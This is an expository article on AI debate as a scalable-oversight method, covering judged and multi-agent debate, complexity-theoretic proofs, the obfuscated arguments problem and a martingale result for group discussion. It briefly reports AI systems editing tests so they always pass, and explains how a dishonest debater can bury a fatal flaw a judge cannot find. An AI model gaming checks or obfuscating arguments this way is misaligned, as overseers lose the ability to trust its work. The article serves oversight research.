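# AI debate as a method of oversight: the martingale result for open discussion, the rules meant to overcome it, and the evidence on judge accuracy

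## Two procedures called debate, and what a martingale is

"AI debate" refers to two different procedures in which artificial intelligence systems exchange arguments about a question. In *judged debate*, two systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, human or machine, who picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In *multi-agent debate*, several language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) answer a question separately, read one another's answers, revise their own and then, usually, vote. Du, Li and colleagues used an early version in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) to get more accurate answers from existing models.

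Both procedures rest on the hope that argument favours the truth. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved a result that seems to weaken that hope. In their model of multi-agent debate, and under stated assumptions, an agent's belief in the right answer is on average the same after a discussion as before it. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale. The two procedures differ in details that affect how much the result tells us about debate.

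### Supervising work the judge could not have done

Developers train many AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare outputs and training pushes the system towards whatever they rated highly. This works only while people can tell good output from bad. Irving and colleagues describe increasingly hard tasks. In the easiest, a person can label images and let a system imitate the labels. In a harder one, the person could not steer an oddly built robot through a backflip but can recognise a good backflip when the robot does one. In the hardest, an answer may contain a flaw so subtle that the person misses it even with a full explanation. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let a weaker evaluator supervise a more capable AI system in such cases.

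Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The project involves dozens of choices, each with several defensible options. The agent must also follow unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert reading the finished paper and code would struggle to tell whether the agent had followed these rules. The supervisor's mistakes also have consequences beyond the one paper. In badly configured programming exercises, AI systems have learned to edit the tests so that the tests always pass, and Li and colleagues cite work in which this led to dishonest behaviour in tasks unrelated to code.

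One remedy is to let another AI help the judge, but then the judge has to decide whether to trust the helper. Debate adds an opponent that gains by exposing the helper's errors.

Testing any such method is awkward because someone has to know the right answers to score the judge. Experimenters usually get around this with *sandwiching*, which the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes as giving AI assistance to a non-expert and seeing whether the pair reaches the level of an expert. In a common version, the questions are about a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The judge has never read the story, but the debaters have it and can show verified quotations from it. *Judge accuracy* is the share of questions on which the judge's final verdict is correct. With two possible answers, guessing yields 50%.

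### Judged debate, step by step

In the form that most experiments use, a judged debate runs like this:

1. Two debaters, often copies of the same model, receive a question.
2. The experimenter assigns each of them one of two opposing answers.
3. They argue for a fixed number of rounds, either taking turns or writing at the same time.
4. The judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer.
5. If the debate serves as training, the debater whose answer the judge chose earns the reward, and the other loses by the same amount.

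In the 2018 proposal, the debaters state their own answers instead of being assigned them, and both may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues illustrate the proposal with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the judge now favours Alaska. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may feel sure at each of these points and be wrong, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that it expects would change the judge's mind.

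The debaters never list everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. They follow one line of objection and reply, and the judge only has to decide the final point. They also cannot change their answers. If Alice had responded to the case for Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali had already beaten Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule is unnatural compared with human discussion, where people learn from each other as they talk. The rule is there because the game is meant to reward whoever gave the best answer at the outset.

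In a judged debate, only the judge may change position, and the judge decides the outcome. The main aim is to produce a training signal, so that after training the system can state its answer without a debate. The method depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues' proposal, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether this holds in a given setting as a question for experiment. Some researchers also have a more immediate use in mind, which is to catch false statements when a system makes them. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes such checks from training methods that make honesty the best policy, and a debate could serve as either.

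Later work has loosened the rule about assigned sides. In the "open debate" of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway and its opponent argues for the other. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) goes further by letting a critic agree with the first debater's solution if it finds no fault, in which case both can win or both can lose. Even in that version, neither side may switch once the speeches have begun.

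### Multi-agent debate, step by step

Du and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a school arithmetic problem, which asks for the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent works out 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and correctly answers 595. The other makes an algebra error and answers 225. Each agent then receives the other's solution and is asked to update its response. The mistaken agent accepts the 140 rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. After one more exchange, it also answers 595.

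Choi and colleagues describe the general form of the procedure. Each of $N$ agents first answers independently. In every later round, each agent sees the previous answers of some or all of the others, and all agents revise simultaneously. After $T$ rounds, a vote returns the most frequent answer. Agents may change their positions in any round, and there is no separate judge. Agents are not rewarded for winning, and the procedure does not change the models. The aim is a better answer to the current question, although Du and colleagues mention that the results could also serve as training data.

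In the gem problem the right answer spread, but the procedure does not guarantee this. An agent that can be persuaded to give up the wrong answer, 225, can presumably also be persuaded to give up the right one, 595. Du and colleagues noticed that their agents were rather "agreeable", which they thought might result from training on human feedback. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

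A fair test of the discussion compares it with the *initial vote*, the most common answer among the agents before any of them has read another's work. Polling several agents often beats asking one, so a gain over a single agent may not come from the debate at all. In the original experiments, which mostly used three agents and two rounds, a single agent scored 77% on grade-school mathematics, a vote without discussion scored 81%, and debate scored 85%. The paper reports uncertainties of three to four points on each figure, so the difference between the vote and debate could be chance. On strings of arithmetic operations the corresponding scores were 67%, 69% and 81.8%, and most of that gain seems to come from the discussion.

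The most common answer can win a vote without support from most of the agents. If five agents answer A, A, B, C and D, A wins the initial vote with two of the five votes. That is a *plurality*, meaning more votes than any other answer. An *absolute majority* would require three. Researchers often use "majority vote" for both, which matters only when a rule or a proof depends on the difference.

Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies of multi-agent debate and found no widely accepted definition of the term. Most designs let every agent read every other agent's answer verbatim and end with a vote, but some appoint a judge to manage the exchange and decide the result. Because both procedures can have a judge, it is safer to tell them apart by whether the decider is weaker than the debaters and whether the debaters must keep to their sides.

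### Consultancy, and the judge working alone

A standard baseline for testing whether a judged debate helps is *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer with no opponent and the judge may question it. This resembles ordinary chatbot use, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person who must decide whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy.

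In the usual experiment, the consultant argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. Kenton and colleagues run every question both ways. They intend this as a worst case of RLHF, in which the people giving feedback cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones and the system has learned to argue for either equally well.

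The same design makes consultancy easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues concede. Sudhir and colleagues object that a win for debate over consultancy shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses its own answer instead, but this makes consultancy artificially hard to beat. In the reading tasks of Kenton and colleagues, the consultant model chose correctly on 88% of questions. A judge who simply believed it would score 88% without supervising anything, and would be wrong on the remaining 12%, where supervision was needed.

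Debate is therefore also compared with a judge who answers alone. When the judge and the debaters see the same material, as in a mathematics problem, this is the more demanding test, because debate is useful only if it makes the judge more accurate. The test is much less demanding in the story experiments, where the unaided judge knows nothing of the text and almost any quotation will help. The accuracy to match in those experiments is that of a judge who has read the whole story.

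In a variant, the same judges answer before and after the debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded each judge's answer and confidence before showing the debate. Without those first answers, a reader couldn't tell whether a final accuracy of 60% was a gain from 40% or no change. The first answers also show whether the debate moved each judge toward the correct answer or away from it.

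### Martingales, and sequences that drift

Movement in both directions is what the language of martingales describes. Take a gambler who bets one dollar on heads at every toss of a coin, and write $X_n$ for the gambler's wealth after $n$ tosses, with debts allowed. If the coin is fair and the gambler has 50 dollars now, the next toss leaves either 51 or 49, each with probability one half. The average of the two is 50. The sequence is a *martingale*: given everything that has happened so far, the expected next value equals the present value,

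$$E[X_{n+1} \mid X_0, \dots, X_n] = X_n.$$

(The full definition also requires the expected size of each $X_n$ to be finite, which is automatic here.)

If a bent coin comes up heads with probability 0.6, each toss brings an expected gain of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 dollars. This expected change from one step to the next is the *drift*, and a martingale has zero drift. With upward drift, the wealth is a *submartingale*, a sequence whose expected next value is at least its present value. If heads comes up with probability only 0.4, the drift is −0.2 dollars per toss and the wealth is a *supermartingale*, whose expected next value is at most its present value. "Sub" refers to the present value, which is at or below the expected next value, so the prefixes look backwards to most people at first.

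Because the definitions use "at least" and "at most", every martingale is also a submartingale and a supermartingale. *Martingales* (2006), a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, includes this as an exercise. A proof that a quantity is a submartingale therefore rules out an expected loss, but establishing an expected gain takes a further argument.

A martingale's value can change even though its expected value does not. After 100 tosses of the fair coin, the gambler's expected wealth is still 50 dollars, but the standard deviation is 10 dollars, and some gamblers will have done very well. Beliefs can behave the same way. Suppose an agent gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, and a discussion then leaves it certain of the right answer in 60% of cases and of a wrong answer in the other 40%. Its expected belief in the right answer is still 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The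 discussion has made the agent certain without raising its expected belief in the right answer, so agreement at the end of a discussion does not by itself show that the group learned anything.

Choi and colleagues proved their martingale theorem for multi-agent debate, where agents revise their beliefs in response to one another's answers. In a judged debate, the debaters keep their sides, and the belief that matters is that of a judge, who reads their arguments and cannot decide by counting how many agents give each answer. Whether the theorem also applies to judged debate depends on what its proof assumes.

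Four kinds of evidence help show whether either procedure works. Proofs establish what follows from a mathematical model's assumptions about how agents and judges behave. Round-by-round measurements of group discussions show how often language models switch from wrong answers to right ones and the reverse. Other experiments compare the accuracy of human and AI judges with and without a debate. Training experiments come closest to the 2018 proposal, because they reward debaters for winning and then check whether answers have become more accurate.

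## Proofs about two debaters and a judge

Irving and colleagues first made the case for judged debate in 2018. They ran a small experiment on images of handwritten digits, but argued mainly by analogy with computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. They then worked out how hard a question this judge could settle with the help of two debaters who play perfectly.

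### One path through a tree of claims

Suppose Alice claims that a new bridge is ready to open, and Bob denies it. The claim is true if the foundations and the steel are both sound. The foundations are sound if they passed either an inspection or a load test, and the steel is sound if it passed either a factory test or a laboratory test. In fact, the foundations failed the inspection but passed the load test, and the steel failed both tests, so Alice's claim is false.

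Alice's claim is true only if both parts hold, so Bob challenges the one he thinks is weaker, the steel. That part holds if either of its tests passed, so Alice names the test she thinks is more likely to have passed. Both failed, so the judge looks up the one result she names and gives Bob the win. If Bob had challenged the foundations instead, Alice would have pointed to the load test and won with a false claim.

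The same game works on deeper trees. The debater who denies a claim chooses the branch when every part must hold, and the debater who defends it chooses when one part is enough. If the original claim is true, Alice can keep the debate on true claims whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob can keep it on false ones whatever Alice does. So if the debaters choose well, the judge's check at the end gives the right answer to the whole question. The judge needs to check only one end point, even in a tree that splits in two at each of 30 levels and so has about a billion of them.

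In symbols, Alice can win a debate on question $q$ if

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1.$$

The first debater needs an opening statement $x_0$ such that, for every reply $x_1$, she has an answer $x_2$, and so on, until the judge $H$ accepts. With no statements, the judge works alone and can settle the problems in the class P, those that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. With one statement, the judge can settle the problems in NP, where finding a solution may be hard but checking it is easy. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle the problems in PSPACE, those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one example. The proof is short because a textbook theorem shows that every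 PSPACE problem can be written as an alternating sequence of statements and replies like the one above.

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many prime numbers lie below some huge number. As a small example, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and to reach seven she has to overstate at least one half. She says four up to 8, which is correct, and three from 9 to 16, which is one too many. Bob picks the upper half. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, Bob picks 13 to 16, and two rounds later Alice is defending the claim that 15 is prime. A range of $2^n$ numbers takes $n$ rounds, so this one takes four. The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and check whether one number is prime at the end.

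The judge does not need to read most of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation and Bob points to a step he disputes. The judge reads only Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and the two earlier results that feed into it. For a circuit of $s$ elementary logical operations, the judge reads at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, or about 23 bits for a million operations.

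These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know how many primes each half contains. For numbers of up to $n$ binary digits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps. For 200 digits, that is about $10^{30}$ steps, more than any real debater could carry out.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

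*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano had changed the rules several times to stop the dishonest side from dodging questions or exploiting vague wording. One change was *cross-examination*, which lets a debater question a saved copy of the opponent. The copy has no access to the later debate, so the opponent cannot quietly reinterpret an early statement to suit a later one. Even under the improved rules, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

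They illustrate it with a large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime without revealing its factors, but finding the factors may be far beyond either debater. Alice claims that the number is prime. She argues that it has no prime factor below some value $X$ and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. If he guesses, Alice can split the range again without knowing where the flaw is herself.

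Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a real debate, since Bob might convince the judge that his failure to find a factor means little because factoring is so hard. The arguments about physics were harder to expose, and Barnes and Christiano describe a general method for building them. The debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues for that subclaim in the same way, and keeps repeating the process. After enough repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that the wrong answer follows easily.

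The judge cannot reject every argument that Bob says must contain a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say this about an honest argument. Checking steps at random does not help much, because all the steps in an honest argument are correct and so are almost all the steps in an obfuscated one. If each claim rests on ten subclaims and the argument goes four levels deep, a single false end point among 10,000 can ruin it, and a random path has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching that end point. Honest arguments were also long. Two that Barnes and Christiano wrote out had around 30 claims each with less than half the tree filled in, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about an end point to side with the honest debater.

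Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could guide a judge through arguments too large for anyone to write out. They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater can verify with that power.

### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, gave up on exploring a tree and had Alice write everything down. The task in their model is a set of instructions that takes $T$ steps to carry out. Some of the steps call for human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The debate has three moves:

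1. Alice writes out every step with its result, and predicts what a person would say wherever the instructions call for human judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone, and consults a person at most once.

Bob can check the transcript from beginning to end, and every step is small enough to judge, so Alice cannot hide a flaw. The honest debater needs about $T \log T$ steps of computation, not much more than the task itself takes, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the task.

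People disagree about many such judgements, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also proved a version in which each human answer is random, as if from a person drawn from a crowd. Alice now states a probability for each answer, and the two debaters jointly produce a random number that determines which answer goes into the transcript. If Bob objects to a probability, the judge asks a number of people and checks it against their answers.

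This version needs a stability assumption. A task is *K-Lipschitz* if a shift of at most $\varepsilon$ in the probability of every human answer shifts the probability of the final result by less than $K\varepsilon$. For example, changing a few people's answers barely moves a poll's average, but changing even one can alter whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. The honest debater now does about $K^2 T \log T$ work and the judge needs about $K^2$ human judgements, so the judge saves little unless $K$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{T}$. The honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises this probability.

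The drawback is that Alice must produce a complete argument that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same work, explains that this may be impractical because an AI system may have learned shortcuts in training that solve a problem in far fewer steps than any argument a person could follow. Alice could then state only the results of her shortcuts and expand whichever one Bob disputes. But if one result is wrong and Bob cannot tell which, he faces an obfuscated argument again.

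### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the tree and made Bob's job easier. He no longer has to find the flaw. He only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong:

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true.
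2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into $q$ subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. These imply a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from his old one in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the gap. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
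4. Alice picks a subclaim and the debate continues there. After $d$ levels, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates and settles the last payment.

Suppose Alice obfuscates by offering ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His estimates therefore give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and make the original claim certainly false. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate for it is off by only ten percentage points. If she obfuscates again at the next level, his error shrinks to about one point. Her reward depends on the size of his errors, so it is very small.

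Most dishonest arguments are less tidy, and the general proof handles them by repeatedly correcting Bob's estimates. The estimates start out arbitrary. Whenever Alice has a way to tell them from the truth, the proof uses it to adjust them. After a limited number of adjustments, she can find no substantial error on average over the questions. The resulting Bob needs on the order of $q\,2^{3q}\,n d^2/\eta^2$ operations, each of which may consult Alice's own model, where $n$ is the length of the question and $\eta$ is a small payoff that he may concede. The factor $2^{3q}$ is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the method suits only arguments that split into a few parts at a time. The adjustments also require the true answers, so nobody could carry them out in practice. The proof shows that a Bob of this size exists, but training would still have to find one.

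An honest Alice also has to be able to win, and for this she needs a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. Without stability, Bob could be badly wrong about a claim and spread his error so thinly over the subclaims that Alice would gain almost nothing by exposing it. With a stable argument whose parts she can all answer, she can secure an average payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any Bob. Conversely, for every strategy Alice might adopt, some Bob of the size above holds her average payoff to at most

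$$\frac{\text{share of questions she answers correctly}}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta.$$

Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. But she can lose if she is right and has only unstable arguments. Mathematical proofs often have this problem, since a single false step can invalidate the conclusion, while a scientific finding based on many studies usually holds even if a few of them are wrong. A dishonest Alice gains nothing from instability, because Bob's side of the guarantee does not depend on whether her arguments are stable.

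The original version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Chen, Li and Xun, who later joined as authors, found the mistake and fixed it by using the separate probability of each subclaim. The corrected guarantee holds only on average over questions, so Alice may get away with a lie on some of them. It also assumes that Alice chooses a strategy first and that Bob then finds a good response to that particular strategy (a Stackelberg equilibrium).

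### Choosing which subclaim to check

Li and colleagues removed both weaknesses in October 2026 with a simpler protocol:

1. Alice breaks the claim into $q$ subclaims and says which of them are true. Her answers must imply the claim she is defending.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit $\rho$, Alice loses at once.
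3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those on which the conclusion depends most, and the debate continues there.
4. After $d$ levels, a person judges the last claim. Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

Li and colleagues illustrate sensitivity with a claim that is true if most published papers on a subject support it. Suppose Alice reports that 66 of 99 papers support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she has misreported at least 17. Without knowing anything about the papers, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, just over a quarter, of finding a false report. If Alice had reported 50 supporting papers, a single false report could change the majority, and a random pick might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The sensitivity is about 3.9 when Alice reports 66 supporting papers and 50 when she reports 50.

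The general definition covers any rule for combining subclaims. Give each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i \geq 0$ so that every set $B$ of answers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total that makes this possible:

$$\min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \geq 1 \ \text{ for every such set } B.$$

Complexity theorists call this quantity *fractional block sensitivity*, and it is equivalent to the stability condition of prover-estimator debate. Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would overturn it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1. All the weights total at most $\rho$. Bob therefore picks a false answer with probability at least $1/\rho$ at each level, and Alice loses the whole debate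 with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$.

A single debate may be unlikely to catch a lie. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, the chance can be as low as 1 in 64, and raising it to 99% then takes about 300 repetitions. Checking every end point of a tree with 99 subclaims per claim would take almost a million judgements. In each debate, an honest Alice has to split $d$ claims and answer the $q$ subclaims of each. She always wins if she can do this within the sensitivity limit.

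The guarantee applies to each question separately. Each debater also does best by following the rules honestly, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than searching for a Stackelberg equilibrium.

They also proved that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. Suppose that every claim in the tree has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$. Even if Bob is honest, works with the judge and sees the whole tree from the start, the two of them need at least $(1 - 2\varepsilon)\rho^d$ human judgements to keep their probability of error to $\varepsilon$ or less. In the example with 64, an error rate of 10% requires at least 52. With fewer, there is always some set of end points that they are unlikely to examine and that would change the answer if reversed. The count includes judgements that Bob predicts for himself, so the bound also applies to doubly-efficient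 debate, in which the judge consults a person only once but Bob has to examine the entire transcript.

The lower bound assumes that the debaters and the judge can only ask for human judgements, and know nothing about how people reach them. Further assumptions about the judgements might allow a more efficient method, perhaps one without an opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) designed protocols in which a single AI system convinces the judge. According to Li and colleagues, these work if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong, or if the judgements follow a certain kind of algebraic rule.

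### What the proofs assume

All of these theorems assume that the debaters play well. Bob could have lost the debate about the bridge by attacking the foundations, and a proof that he had a winning move would not have helped him find it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier proofs mostly assume the debaters already know the judge, although the purpose of debate is to train the debaters. In their model, the debaters know only a set of possible judges and learn from one verdict at a time. Lechner and colleagues found problems that cooperating debaters learn to answer correctly after a fixed number of mistakes, but that opposed debaters can never learn to answer correctly.

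The judge must also be right about the small claim at the end. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that the proofs treat human judgements as the definition of what is correct. Doubly-efficient debate allows for people who disagree at random, but if most people share a mistake, the mistake counts as the truth and the honest debater must argue for it. Irving and colleagues worried about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion already seems right. Occasional wrong verdicts can do lasting damage during training. Lechner and colleagues built problems that debaters can learn with $d$ mistakes under a perfect judge, but on which $k$ wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes at least proportional to $d \times k$. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is shown the answer after each attempt, a learner given $k$ wrong labels can limit the resulting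 mistakes to about $k$ plus some smaller terms.

The question must also break into parts that a person can judge, and for the two protocols that resist obfuscation, the answer must not be too sensitive to any one part. Barnes and Christiano think many important decisions can't be broken down this way. An expert may be justified by long experience in being 90% confident, but unable to write down an argument that a layperson could verify step by step.

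Finally, the rules decide who defends a claim and who attacks it. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's estimates change from one claim to the next, but they are moves in a game with payoffs, and the proof does not depend on whether either debater adopts the other's view. None of these models includes a group whose opinion shifts from round to round, or a judge who starts with a belief and updates it by Bayes' rule as the debaters present their arguments.

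## Proof that open group discussion brings no expected gain

Choi and colleagues built a mathematical model of how agents' opinions shift from round to round in multi-agent debate. The model represents each agent as a list of numbers and each message as just the answer it contains. This leaves out most of what language models write to each other, but it makes it possible to calculate the effect of discussion.

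### Weights, answers and counts

Suppose a question has $K$ possible answers, numbered so that answer 1 is the correct one. The agents do not know this. At round $t$, agent $i$ holds a positive weight for each answer:

$$\alpha_{i,t} = \left(\alpha_{i,t}^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha_{i,t}^{(K)}\right).$$

An agent with weights (3, 2) leans towards answer 1 by three to two. It answers in two random steps. First it draws a list of probabilities from a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard distribution over lists of numbers that add up to 1, whose shape depends on the weights. Then it draws one answer using those probabilities. With weights (3, 2), the first step might produce 0.7 and 0.3 on one occasion and 0.45 and 0.55 on another. Averaged over the first step, the chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight:

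$$P(y_{i,t} = k) = \frac{\alpha_{i,t}^{(k)}}{\sum_j \alpha_{i,t}^{(j)}}.$$

The agent's *belief* in the correct answer, written $p_{i,t}$, is this share for answer 1. For example, weights of (3, 2) give a belief of 3/5, or 0.6. In this model, an agent's belief in the correct answer is also the probability that it gives that answer when asked.

The random draws imitate how language models produce text. A model picks each word partly by chance, so it can give different answers to the same question. An agent with weights (3, 2) errs only because of this randomness. It would always be right if it always gave the answer with the larger weight, but it answers in proportion to its weights, so it is wrong 40% of the time.

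After everyone has answered, agent $i$ reads the answers of its *neighbours*, a set $\mathcal{N}(i)$ that includes the agent itself. It counts how many of them gave each answer and adds the counts to its weights:

$$\alpha_{i,t} = \alpha_{i,t-1} + c_{i,t}.$$

If an agent with weights (3, 2) reads four answers for option 1 and one for option 2, its weights become (7, 3) and its belief in option 1 rises from 0.6 to 0.7. An agent with weights (300, 200) also starts with a belief of 0.6, but the same five answers raise it only to 0.602. The larger an agent's total weight, the less its belief changes in response to the same answers. All agents then answer again from their new weights, and after the last round the group votes.

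Adding the counts to the weights follows from Bayes' rule for an agent with a Dirichlet distribution. The agent starts with a density proportional to $\prod_k \theta_k^{\alpha^{(k)}-1}$ over the unknown probabilities $\theta_k$. If it treats the answers it reads as independent draws from those probabilities, the likelihood of the counts is proportional to $\prod_k \theta_k^{c^{(k)}}$. Multiplying the two gives an updated density proportional to $\prod_k \theta_k^{\alpha^{(k)}+c^{(k)}-1}$, which is a Dirichlet distribution with the counts added to the weights.

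The unknown quantity in this calculation is how often each answer turns up. An agent that reads four answers for option 1 learns that option 1 is popular but has no separate way to learn whether it is correct. *When Debate Helps* (2026) makes the same point about the update, which records how often an answer appears but not whether it is correct.

### Why the expected belief does not change

The martingale theorem has one condition, which is that an agent's belief in the correct answer equals the average belief of its neighbours. If $\bar p$ stands for that average at round $t-1$, the condition is

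$$\bar p = p_{i,t-1}.$$

If this holds at every round, the agent's belief is a martingale. Given all the weights at round $t-1$,

$$E[p_{i,t} \mid \alpha_{t-1}] = p_{i,t-1}.$$

The proof takes only a few lines. Let $S$ be the agent's total weight before it reads the answers, $n$ the number of answers it reads, and $c$ the number of those that are correct. Before reading, its weight on the correct answer is $S p_{i,t-1}$. Afterwards its belief is

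$$p_{i,t} = \frac{S\,p_{i,t-1} + c}{S + n}.$$

Only $c$ is random here. Neighbour $j$ gives the correct answer with probability $p_{j,t-1}$, so the expected value of $c$ is the sum of these probabilities, or $n\bar p$. (This step does not require the answers to be independent, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.) Putting $n\bar p$ in place of $c$ gives

$$E[p_{i,t} \mid \alpha_{t-1}] = \frac{S\,p_{i,t-1} + n\bar p}{S+n} = p_{i,t-1} + \frac{n}{S+n}\left(\bar p - p_{i,t-1}\right).$$

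The last term is the drift. If the neighbours' average belief equals the agent's own, the drift is zero, which proves the theorem.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, write the update as a weighted average of the agent's old belief and the share of correct answers it has just read. On average, that share equals its neighbours' average belief, so the agent moves towards that belief whether or not it is closer to the truth. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) uses the same model and the same condition, under which the drift from the neighbours cancels.

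The condition holds most naturally when all the agents start with the same weights and read everyone's answers. They then all add the same counts in every round, so their weights stay identical and each agent's belief always equals the average. Choi and colleagues use this arrangement in their main experiments, with copies of one model. They note that the condition also holds when each agent is isolated and rereads only its own last answer, or when the agents form separate groups with identical members and no contact between groups.

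### Pólya's urn

Choi and colleagues note that their result is closely related to Pólya's urn, a probability model from the 1920s. Pemantle (2007) recounts in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that Pólya introduced it partly to describe the spread of infectious disease. For example, an urn might start with three white balls and two black ones. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another ball of the same colour.

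White balls start as 3/5 of the urn. After one draw, their share is 4/6 with probability 0.6 and 3/6 with probability 0.4, so the expected share is still 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The share of white balls is a martingale. If white stands for the correct answer, the urn behaves exactly like an isolated agent in the model, which draws an answer in proportion to its weights and then adds one to that answer's weight.

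A group of five identical agents who all read one another also behaves like a single urn. Each round, we draw five balls instead of one, putting each back before drawing the next, and then add five new balls matching the colours drawn. Chen and Kuba (2011), in *On generalized Pólya urn models*, analysed a similar urn in which the drawn balls go back only at the end of each round. The share of white balls is a martingale in that model too.

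The share moves less and less as the urn fills. *A martingale approach for Pólya urn processes* (2020) gives a formula for the size of the next change in the one-ball urn. When white has a share of 0.6, the standard deviation of the next change is about 0.08 if the urn holds five balls and about 0.001 if it holds 500. The share therefore settles, but nobody can know in advance where. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the final share is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If it starts with three white and two black, the final share follows a beta distribution with an average of 0.6, and there is a 31% chance that black ends up with more than half. According to Pemantle, economists call it "lock-in" when early luck becomes permanent in this way.

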